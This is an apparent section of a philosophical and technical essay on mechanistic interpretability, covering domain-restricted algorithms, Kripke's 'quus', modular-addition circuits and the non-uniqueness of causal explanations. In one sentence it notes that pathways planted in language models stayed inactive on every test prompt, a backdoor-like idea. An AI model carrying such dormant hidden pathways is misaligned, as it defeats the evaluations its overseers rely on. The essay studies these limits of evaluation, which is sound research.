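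We should check whether something else caused a failure before narrowing the explanation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. It would therefore have been premature to narrow the claim about the models' competence after the first study.

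The trained same-or-different network passed one such test by solving the task for objects absent from its training data. Its B1 and B2 are therefore not tied to particular objects. But random lists of numbers represented both the old and new objects, so this result is evidence only about new objects of a familiar kind, and the arrows are a new kind of object.

Language models are harder cases. A model might correctly judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers, and we would want to know whether it can do the same with Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers can better predict success on such variants if they first locate the algorithm's variables inside the model. Roughly, the model succeeds when it processes the new input with the algorithm it already uses.

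The value of a restricted explanation depends on what we want from it. If the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more we could demand than a causal match. They add that researchers are almost never in this position. Researchers see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do on other inputs, or after further training. They can't use an algorithm known to hold only for shapes and faces to predict what the system will do with arrows.

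## The argument that the algorithm was never the mechanism

If an algorithm accounts for a system's answers about faces but not about arrows, we can restrict it to faces. A critic may reply that the algorithm didn't produce the answers about faces either, and only happened to agree with them. For a neural network, this argument has three premises:

1. The same weights process every input.
2. To call an algorithm the network's mechanism is to say what produces the outputs, which implies what the network would do on other inputs.
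3. On some inputs outside the tested domain, the network does something else.

The conclusion is that the algorithm did not produce the outputs inside the domain either.

Premise 1 holds for every network discussed so far, because the weights stay fixed after training. This makes the argument look stronger for networks than for people, who may switch methods when they are tired or in a hurry. Whether premise 3 holds has to be tested.

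Premise 2 depends on what we expect from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as a search for explanations that are, among other things, "ontic" and "causal-mechanistic". Roughly, such explanations describe what is really in the network and how it produces the output, so they should tell us more than a list of past outputs would. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's related view that we are justified in attributing a representation to a system only if the representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. They find this sensible, at least when we want to predict the system's behaviour in new cases.

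### Two networks that return their input

We can test the argument on two small networks. Each takes one number, x, and returns it unchanged when x is a whole number from 0 to 10.

The copying network computes ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 10). For inputs up to 10, the unit ReLU(x − 10) is zero, so the output is x. At 12, that unit is 2, so the output is 12 − 2 × 2 = 8.

The lookup network has eleven detectors, one for each whole number from 0 to 10. A detector is 1 when x is its own number and 0 when x is any other whole number. The network multiplies each detector by a stored answer and adds up the results. An input of 7 switches on the detector for 7, whose stored answer is 7, while an input of 12 switches on nothing, so the output is 0. (We can build the detectors from ReLU units too. For example, ReLU(x − 6) − 2 × ReLU(x − 7) + ReLU(x − 8) is 1 when x is 7 and 0 at every other whole number.)

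The proposed algorithm, "return the input", mispredicts the output of both networks on input 12. We can set the contribution of one part at a time to zero to see how the networks differ inside the domain.

| Network and silenced part | Output for 3 | Output for 7 | Output for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network, nothing silenced | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Copying network, ReLU(x − 10) silenced | 3 | 7 | 12 |
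| Copying network, ReLU(x) silenced | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Lookup network, nothing silenced | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Lookup network, detector for 7 silenced | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the copying network, a single unit carries every number from 0 to 10 to the output. The unit that causes the error at 12 contributes nothing on those inputs, and without it the network returns 12 correctly. In the lookup network, silencing the detector for 7 removes the answer for 7 and leaves the other ten answers unchanged. Each answer depends on its own detector, and no part of the network passes on numbers in general.

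All three premises are true of both networks. The conclusion is true of the lookup network, which never copied its input, but false of the copying network, which copied inputs up to 10. The argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so it is invalid, and a failure at 12 doesn't by itself show what the network did at 7.

The rule "return x up to 10, and 20 − x after that" describes all the copying network's outputs for inputs of 0 or more, so a critic could argue that this was always its real rule and that the network never copied either. But if a network must copy every number to count as copying 7, then by the same standard a pocket calculator never adds, because it can only handle numbers up to a certain length.

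One could also object that the silencing test creates an unusual state. Silencing the detector for 7 on an input of 7 leaves all eleven detectors off, which never happens on any input from 0 to 10 when nothing is silenced. But we can reach the same verdict without creating unusual states by recording which parts are active. Only the detector for 3 is on for an input of 3, and only the detector for 7 is on for an input of 7, so the two answers come through different parts.

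Interchange interventions can miss this difference. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, "the number", and the alignment map assigns it to all eleven detectors together. If we run the lookup network on 3 but copy in all the detector values from a run on 7, the output is 7, as the algorithm predicts. The IIA is 100% inside the domain, as it is for the copying network when we swap its two units together. So "return the input" is correct about the lookup network up to 10 if we take it to mean only that some internal state stands for the number and determines the output. If we take it to mean that every number goes through the same route, it is false, even at 7.

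In a larger network, silencing can also miss parts that matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that this can happen when several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose two units each compute x and the network outputs the larger value. Silencing either unit changes nothing, but silencing both reduces the output to 0. In the copying network, we know that ReLU(x − 10) does nothing for inputs up to 10 because we can calculate that its value is 0, not just because silencing it has no effect.

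### Same weights, different working parts

Premise 1 is too weak to support the argument. The copying network has the same weights on every input, but they don't all contribute to every output. The argument needs the stronger premise that the same parts produce, in the same way, both the right outputs inside the domain and the wrong outputs outside it. This is false of the copying network, because the error at 12 comes from a unit that was inactive up to 10.

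It isn't true of the lookup network either. The network gives the wrong output for 12 because none of its detectors turn on, so the error doesn't come from the detectors that give the right answers. We can still conclude that the network never copied numbers by a single route, but that conclusion comes from tests on 3 and 7 and doesn't require any input above 10.

The stronger premise does fit the small same-or-different network. When the distance d1 within the first pair is at least as large as the distance d2 within the second, the network's formula simplifies to:

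Y = ReLU(0.01 × d1 − 1.99 × d2)

A positive Y means the network treats one pair as matching and the other as different. If d1 is 1 and d2 is 0, Y is 0.01, which gives the right answer. If both are 1, the weighted sum is −1.98, so Y is 0, which is also right. If d1 is 300 and d2 is 1, as for the input (0,300,0,1), Y is 1.01, which is wrong. The same weighted sum produces all three answers, and no extra part is involved at 300.

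In this case, the failure at 300 is good evidence about how the network works inside the domain. The network was weighing distances all along, and the equality algorithm doesn't include distances. A defender of that algorithm can accept this and reply that, for 0s and 1s, weighing distances is how this network tests for equality. The disagreement is then about how much detail an algorithm may leave out, which the failure doesn't settle. But the failure does rule out a separate equality test that something else overrides when the numbers are large.

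Trained networks can contain both copying and lookup structures. Geiger and colleagues mention suggestive evidence that networks develop algorithmic structure as they learn to generalise, with methods that work for new cases gradually replacing memorised answers. A network partway through this change might handle some inputs by lookup and others by a general rule, and we couldn't tell from one failure outside the domain which method it used on any particular input inside it.

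### The puzzle of the two equal inputs

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that an abstraction can pass the formal test in its own domain and still be wrong there. The post describes a model with two inputs (X1 and X2), two intermediate variables (X3 and X4), and an output (X5). X3 copies X1, and X5 copies X3. X2 and X4 have no effect on the output.

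The only inputs considered are (0,0) and (1,1), so X1 and X2 are always equal. The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The alignment map assigns X2 to Y1, X3 to Y2 and X5 to Y3. Someone who reads this chain causally will conclude that X2 causes the output, when in fact X1 does.

The formal test compares the algorithm and the model on each input, both without interventions and with Y2 set to a chosen value. Setting Y2 in the algorithm corresponds to setting X3 in the model.

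| Input and intervention | Model, read as (X2, X3, X5) | Algorithm (Y1, Y2, Y3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| (0,0), with X3 and Y2 set to 1 | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1), with X3 and Y2 set to 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| (1,0), outside the domain | (0,1,1) | (0,0,0) |

The algorithm passes every check inside the domain. Setting X3 to 0 on (0,0), or to 1 on (1,1), changes nothing, so the table omits those cases. The algorithm first fails at (1,0), where it predicts 0 but the model outputs 1.

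The post's author anticipates the objection that the algorithm is a valid abstraction as long as only (0,0) and (1,1) can occur, because the algorithm and the network agree on both inputs. The author answers that interpretability research should discover how a network computes its outputs, not only which outputs it gives. If we examined a network and found that it adds two numbers, we could predict its answer for any new pair. The chain from X2 misdescribes how the network computes its output, and therefore predicts the wrong answer at (1,0). On this view, the explanation was already bad at (1,1), and the failure outside the domain only reveals the problem.

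One commenter replied that we should allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work with high probability on typical inputs, even though adversarial examples are easy to construct, and we want to explain the typical behaviour. Such an explanation should state its conditions, which here means adding "x1 = x2" to the algorithm. The author accepted that this condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the algorithm a good mechanistic explanation on those inputs.

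The author is right that correct predictions aren't enough. The claim that X2 causes the output is about what would happen if X2 changed and X1 stayed the same. The condition "x1 = x2" excludes every input that could test this. Similarly, if we gave a network that adds two numbers only pairs of equal numbers, we couldn't tell that it wasn't doubling the first.

But the formal abstraction may not credit X2 in the first place. On (0,0) and (1,1), the rules "read the value of X2" and "read the value of X1" return the same results, so they are the same function. An alignment map that uses one is therefore identical to a map that uses the other, and X2 gets the credit only in our description of the map. The author could fairly reply that this is the defect, since the model plainly treats X1 and X2 differently and the theory cannot express that difference.

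The verdict depends on whether X1 and X2 may vary separately. A footnote in the post allows readers to treat them as a single variable with the values (0,0) and (1,1). If we do, the algorithm correctly describes how that variable determines X3 and how X3 determines the output, and the question of which half of the pair is responsible doesn't arise. If X1 and X2 are separate variables, we can set X2 to 0 while X1 stays at 1. The output doesn't change, so the algorithm fails. In the exact condition given by Geiger and colleagues, this is the choice of whether the translation covers interventions on X2 alone.

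Even if we restrict the inputs to (0,0) and (1,1), we can find out which of X1 and X2 matters by cutting their connections separately. On the input (1,1), cutting the connection from X1 to X3 changes the output from 1 to 0, but cutting every connection that leads out of X2 changes nothing. This test works as long as the restriction doesn't also forbid internal interventions.

The same issue arises with real data when two features always occur together. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network that labels them "cow" might be responding to the animal or to the grass. We would predict the same labels for all the photographs whether we described the network as a cow detector or a grass detector, but at most one description can be right about what the network responds to. If we restrict the description to cows on grass, its predictions will be correct, but we still won't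 know which feature the network responds to.

Geiger and colleagues would probably say the puzzle is about explanation, not implementation. They deliberately define implementation minimally, and they don't expect every true claim that a system implements an algorithm to be deeply explanatory. They think people often feel that a network doesn't "really" implement an algorithm because of their intuitions about good explanations. This answers the charge that the definition is wrong, but it concedes much of what the post's author wants, since a researcher who has shown only that an algorithm passes the formal test hasn't yet shown that it explains how the network works.

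### Networks built to fail just outside the domain

Another reply to the argument is that it proves too much. A commenter on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* described a way to take any model that an algorithm fits on a finite set of inputs and build another model that fits equally well there and fails just beyond. The construction has four steps:

1. Number the inputs in the domain from 1 to n, and attach to each input its number as a label.
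2. Let the new model ignore the label whenever it is n or less, and otherwise do what the old model did.
3. Let the new model add 1 to every value in the old model's result whenever the label is greater than n.
4. Take an input from the domain and give it the label n + 1.

The algorithm fits the new model on all the original inputs but generally not on the input from step 4. The post's author gave a simpler version in which the inputs are whole numbers. The new model can agree with the old one from 1 to n, and at n + 1 it can give any output that contradicts the algorithm.

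The copying network is an example of this. A network that computes only ReLU(x) copies every whole number. If we add the term −2 × ReLU(x − 10), the output stays the same for inputs up to 10 but is wrong for every larger whole number.

It is hard to believe that one wrong answer outside the domain is enough to show that an algorithm was never the mechanism. If it were, the network that computes ReLU(x) would count as copying 7, but the network with the extra unit would not, even though it does the same calculation on 7 and then subtracts zero. We could also take any network that follows an algorithm and change what it was doing inside the domain by attaching a part that never becomes active there, yet a part that contributes nothing to an output doesn't help produce it.

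The post's author found the construction unsurprising and agreed that researchers need assumptions to exclude such cases. The author said mechanistic interpretability researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The author added that the puzzle's main point was that causal abstractions can misrepresent how a model works. The author saw no reason to expect them to guarantee anything about new inputs, so their failure to do so was never the main point. The puzzle therefore doesn't depend on the final step of the three-premise argument, and the construction doesn't refute it.

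The construction is also a problem for defenders of the algorithm. A network and its altered copy give the same outputs everywhere in the domain, so a perfect score up to 10 doesn't guarantee that the algorithm holds at 11. Anyone who expects it to hold there needs another reason, such as having checked the weights for units that become active only above 10.

Such units don't reduce the error on any training example, so they may be rare, but training can't correct them either. If a ReLU unit is zero on every training example, small changes to its weights don't affect the network's errors, so the examples provide no gradient for adjusting it. Such additions are possible outside toy networks too, since the pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models also stayed inactive on every test prompt.

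### Kripke's "quus"

The altered copies resemble an example from the philosophy of language. In his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines x quus y as x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. If the person meant quus, the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

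All of the person's past answers fit both functions. The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own behaviour and mind, then asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. The question is which function the person was committed to, and therefore which answer they ought to give, not how to calculate 68 + 57.

One reply is that the person was disposed to give sums, and would have answered 125 if asked. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, so we can define another function that matches addition for all the numbers a person could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Supposing that the person had a much larger brain doesn't help because, as Kripke points out, we have no idea what would happen then. The person might go insane or start to follow a rule like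 quus.

Simon Blackburn compared the person to a glass, which we can credit with a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian replied that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with the same physical make-up it has on Earth, but a person who could answer questions about enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. We learn no more about the actual person from knowing that such a brain would give the sum than from knowing that it would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess.

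This part of Kripke's problem hardly affects the two small networks. We can enter 12 and see that one returns 8 and the other 0, so what they would do is determinate. We can even test an idealised version of the copying network, because silencing ReLU(x − 10) is a definite change with a definite result. Researchers can usually find out what a network does on off-distribution inputs in the same way, by running it on them.

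Another part of the problem does apply here. Suppose that someone always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call this a mistake. But if by "plus" she means whatever function matches all her answers, then 28 is correct and she never makes mistakes. A critic who accepts an algorithm as the mechanism only if it matches every output has the same problem, because no network could ever make an error in running its algorithm.

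The philosopher Jared Warren tries to avoid this by counting only answers given in normal situations, when the person is clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that a clear-headed person might still mean some other function and mistakenly give sums instead of that function's values. To exclude every such function, we would apparently have to add that the person means addition, which is what we were trying to establish. Defining "normal inputs" as those on which a network follows the algorithm is circular in a similar way.

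### When a machine counts as malfunctioning

Kripke applied the problem to machines in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program and that different physical systems can run the same program. For example, a mechanical adder may carry a one by turning a gear, while an electronic adder sends a pulse.

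Every physical machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so no machine gives the right product for every pair of numbers. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for inputs below some number N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than any input anyone will ever encounter. What makes it true that a machine multiplies rather than nultiplies?

Kripke argues that malfunctioning isn't a physical property, so the machine's physical structure alone can't establish that it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. Burgess calls this the most crucial point in the whole discussion. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and its physical structure doesn't determine what that is. It can malfunction only as an implementation of a particular program. Burgess adds that, strictly speaking, we must also specify how the physical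 object counts as an implementation of that program. For a neural network, the alignment map specifies this.

Given 12, the copying network outputs 8, which is wrong for the program "return x" but right for "return x up to 10, and 20 − x after that". Silencing ReLU(x − 10) therefore repairs the network relative to the first program and breaks it relative to the second. The weights show that a separate unit causes the output of 8, but we can call this interference only if we have already decided that the network is supposed to copy. A defender who says that the network has a general ability to copy, which something else disrupts, relies on that decision. A defender can avoid it by restricting the algorithm to numbers up to 10.

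The designers' intentions settle what most machines are supposed to do. We know that a calculator is meant to multiply because people built it to do that. Kripke contrasts this with an object that has just fallen from the sky, and argues that the brain is much like that object unless a designer has revealed the brain's purpose. A trained network is somewhere in between. People choose its training examples and its objective, so they have a view about which outputs are correct, but they usually don't choose the algorithm. If they wanted a network that returns any number it is given, they can call the 8 an error. But we can't infer from their intention whether the network copied its input or looked it up.

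*Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that, on Kripke's reading, we may say someone means plus if their answers agree with their community's in enough cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies this to trained models, but points out that other people continually correct a speaker, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If the benchmark for our two networks contains only the numbers from 0 to 10, nothing in it makes 8 or 0 the wrong answer for 12, so we have to supply that standard ourselves.

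*Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes Kripke's argument about machines. According to the paper, Kripke objects that there is no non-circular way to say that a physical system computes one particular function with an infinite domain. The paper replies that the usual definition of physical computation isn't circular and can meet this objection. The domain restriction reading avoids the objection more easily, because the claim "it returns x for whole numbers from 0 to 10" covers only eleven cases, but it leaves open what the network does at 11.

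Some philosophers think we can use simplicity to decide whether someone means plus or quus. David Lewis argued that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, while someone who "quadds" does something different. He also argued that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. He concluded that quaddition is the less natural function and therefore less eligible to be what the person means. James Shaw has recently defended a similar view, that we mean addition because it continues our clear cases in the most regular and uniform way.

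This may be a good way to decide which function a word stands for, but it is an unreliable way to identify a mechanism. For both of our networks, the simplest way to continue the answers from 0 to 10 is to return the input, but only one of them copies its input by a single route. Lewis's remark about what is present in the person suggests a better test, because we can look at what is present in a network. The copying network has one part that handles every number up to 10 and another that changes the answers after that. The lookup network has a different part for each number, so it does something different each time, even though its answers look regular.

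## Whether a match on every input would settle the question

The copying network and the lookup network give the same answers to all eleven numbers in their domain, so even a complete test of those answers can't tell them apart. Researchers can also test every input to some trained networks, and they still disagree about the algorithm. Yet both sides of the dispute about domain restriction concentrate on untested inputs, as if testing them all would end the disagreement.

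### A network with 12,769 inputs

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, so 10 + 5 is 3 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Its possible inputs are the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The researchers trained the network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly memorised the training pairs but only much later got nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

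Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds by rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, the algorithm would work out 10 + 5 as follows:

1. Place each number on a circle and record the cosine and sine of its angle. The angle for 10 is 300° and the angle for 5 is 150°.
2. Combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The sum is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°.
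3. Give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the summed angle minus that answer's own angle. The answer 3 is at 90°, so its score is cos 360° = 1. The answer 4 scores 0.87, and 9 scores −1.
4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would make them hard to tell apart. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Adding 1 moves a point 14 places around one circle and 35, 41, 42 or 52 places around the others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and each of its neighbours scores about −2.

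Most of the evidence for this account came from inside the network. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different method. The paper calls the rotation algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza".

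The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 both make 3. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint for 10 + 5 is at 225°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre, and the midpoint for 1 + 2 is at 45°, at a distance of 0.97. The midpoints are on directly opposite sides of the centre, but doubling their angles brings both to 90°, the position of 3.

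The pizza algorithm multiplies every score by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer therefore scores 0.26 for 10 + 5 and 0.97 for 1 + 2, whereas it scores 1 for both under the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm fails completely on numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always at the centre. For example, 7 + 1 and 8 + 2 have the same midpoint but different answers. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. A network can compensate by using several circles. One network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle, but 91.4% with three.

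Two networks can therefore agree on every answer and still differ in how strongly they favour those answers. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell such networks apart. In a network with fixed attention weights, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (only distance matters) to 1 (distance has no effect). The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary learned attention scored 0.85.

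Although the researchers had a complete list of the 3,481 possible inputs, they had reason to look beyond it, and some of their evidence came from states that none of those inputs produces. They altered the network's representations of the numbers to isolate single circles, and they calculated how the scores would respond to tiny changes in those representations.

Testing every input can also leave a single step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by running the layer responsible on every possible input. This showed that the layer doubles the angle, but not how it does so. The 2024 paper describes the layer as doing a kind of numerical integration.

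### Later attempts to unify the accounts

Researchers then disputed whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that both are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. In that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3. Remainders can't be used in exactly this way when the modulus is a prime such as 59 or 113. Instead, each neuron responds when the answer is in a particular group of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and enough overlapping groups leave only one possible answer.

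In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention formed a flat disc like the one that the pizza algorithm's midpoints fill. They concluded that networks with fixed and learned attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

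This is good evidence that the networks share an early step. But the difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured remains, so the disagreement is partly about how far two networks can differ and still count as running the same algorithm. Testing the networks on more sums could not settle that. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* still described modular addition as fully reverse-engineered and gave the rotation account.

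The same paper found that whether an algorithm looks simple can depend on how we order the inputs. Multiplication modulo 113 had seemed to require a dense mixture of frequencies, but the pattern became simple when the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers then means adding their exponents, which a network can do by rotation.

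A similar dispute concerns networks that learn other group operations. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set, such as the ways of reordering a pack of cards. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied whether networks learn such tasks by a common method. According to McCracken and colleagues, it proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, with rotation as a special case. Stander and others then analyzed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. One coset, for example, contains all the reorderings that move the top card to the bottom. A network can identify the answer by finding several cosets that contain it.

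These domains are also finite. Five cards have 120 reorderings, which make 14,400 pairs of reorderings. McCracken and colleagues argue that their overlapping groups of numbers generalise cosets, which would connect the two kinds of task, but they present this as a conjecture for others to test.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Although researchers can test a modular addition network on every input, they can't list every explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough for a nearly exhaustive search for explanations. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. There are only four possible inputs, apart from added noise.

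The researchers first tested every circuit by deleting all the neurons and connections outside it. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

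| Input (A, B) | "A or B" | "Not both" | "A without B" | "B without A" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are different algorithms because the intermediate values of the first are the same for (0,1) and (1,0), while those of the second are the same for (0,0) and (1,1). Yet both achieved an IIA of 100%, under 159 different alignment maps in total.

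Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect alignment maps from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

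The totals somewhat overstate the problem because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different neurons. A network with spare capacity may contain several copies of one algorithm, so several of these explanations could be true at once. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. It is harder to reconcile explanations that propose different algorithms and still match the network.

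Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because Méloux and colleagues found that size could not single one out. They also ask why we should reject a quite different account just because it uses one more neuron. They consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. That reply is reasonable for someone who wants a useful model of the network, but it doesn't support the claim that one algorithm is the mechanism and its rival is not.

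Two circuits that agree on four inputs could disagree on others, but testing more distant inputs does not always show which circuit fits the network better. One experiment tested subcircuits of an XOR network with only two neurons in each hidden layer, using noisy inputs and large ones such as (0,10) in place of (0,1). The two best subcircuits matched the full network about equally well. After training with almost no noise, the candidates did differ, but one was more robust to noise while another did better on inputs far from the training data.

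Matching outputs, even on infinitely many inputs, do not generally show that two networks use the same algorithm. One network can compute x + x and another 3x − x, and their outputs will agree for every number.

### Any algorithm, given a complicated enough map

Interchange interventions are supposed to do better than outputs, because they test intermediate steps. But Sutter and colleagues proved that even a perfect result on every such intervention can be uninformative. Their theorem concerns algorithms that solve the same task as the network. It says that for any such algorithm, there is an alignment map under which all interchange interventions have the predicted effects, provided that five assumptions hold:

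- **The inputs are countable.** We could number them one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- **Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.** No two inputs lead to the same internal state.
- **Every layer can lead to every output.** For each possible output, some states of the layer would produce it.
- **The algorithm fits.** The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each variable, with at least one left over in every layer.
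- **The network solves the task.** It gives the right output on every input.

The same-or-different task illustrates why such a map exists. Suppose that a layer has a distinct state for each of the sixteen inputs. We can then tell from a state which input produced it and work out the value that B2 should have. This lets us define new coordinates in which one number is B2 and the others record everything else. A swap may create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. We can let this combination stand for any internal state we like, so we choose one that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The match with the algorithm is then due to our choice of map rather than to the network.

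Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. They reached an IIA of over 80% with flexible non-linear maps on same-or-different networks with random weights. On the name-completion task, they matched an algorithm almost perfectly to untrained language models. These models can't do the task, so the experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% even with the flexible maps.

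One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to these, and in one language model the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Simple maps could also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, though they know of no example of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

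Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and under their minimal definition of implementation, even a strange map gives us a way to control the network in principle. But they think a map is likely to help us predict the network's behavior on new inputs only if the map uses representations "native to how the system works".

Some of the complicated maps do fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. This suggests the map had learned facts about particular names instead of a variable the model uses for all names.

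This second reply raises a problem for complete coverage. If we use all 12,769 sums to find an alignment map, we have no new sums to test it on, so a perfect score on the full domain is weaker evidence than a perfect score on held-back sums. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on the rest, which still covers the whole domain.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

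Another assumption behind wider testing is that the score measures the right thing and only needs more data. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They replaced the signals from outside each circuit and scored the circuit by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. Then they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer. A score "misranks" a pair if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

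They first made the candidates themselves, by swapping parts of known circuits for parts outside them. In four tasks on pretrained language models, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros instead, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs in the greater-than task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher did about 26 percentage points worse on average.

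The misranking rates were 13.2% to 24.4% for circuits found by four automatic search methods, again with signals from other prompts as the replacement. A better search method could raise these rates, because it would be better at finding circuits that score well.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replaced signals, which make the circuit's parts work under conditions absent from the full model. When they restored some of the original signals, the ranking became correct in 96 of 100 cases. They had selected these cases from persistent errors, so the result shows that replaced signals can cause misranking, but not what share of all misranking they cause.

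The researchers also use behaviour to judge which circuit is better. Their test on new prompts still replaces signals from outside the circuit, and a circuit could do well on it by a method that the full model doesn't use. Ten of their tasks partly address this by using models whose mechanisms they already know. Even on those tasks, an altered circuit sometimes scored better than the known mechanism despite reproducing much less of the model's behaviour. Adding prompts would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't restore the replaced signals.

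### Which claims need every input

Testing a network on all 12,769 sums is enough to establish whether it gives an algorithm's answer to every one. The full test is also necessary, unless someone can prove the match from the weights.

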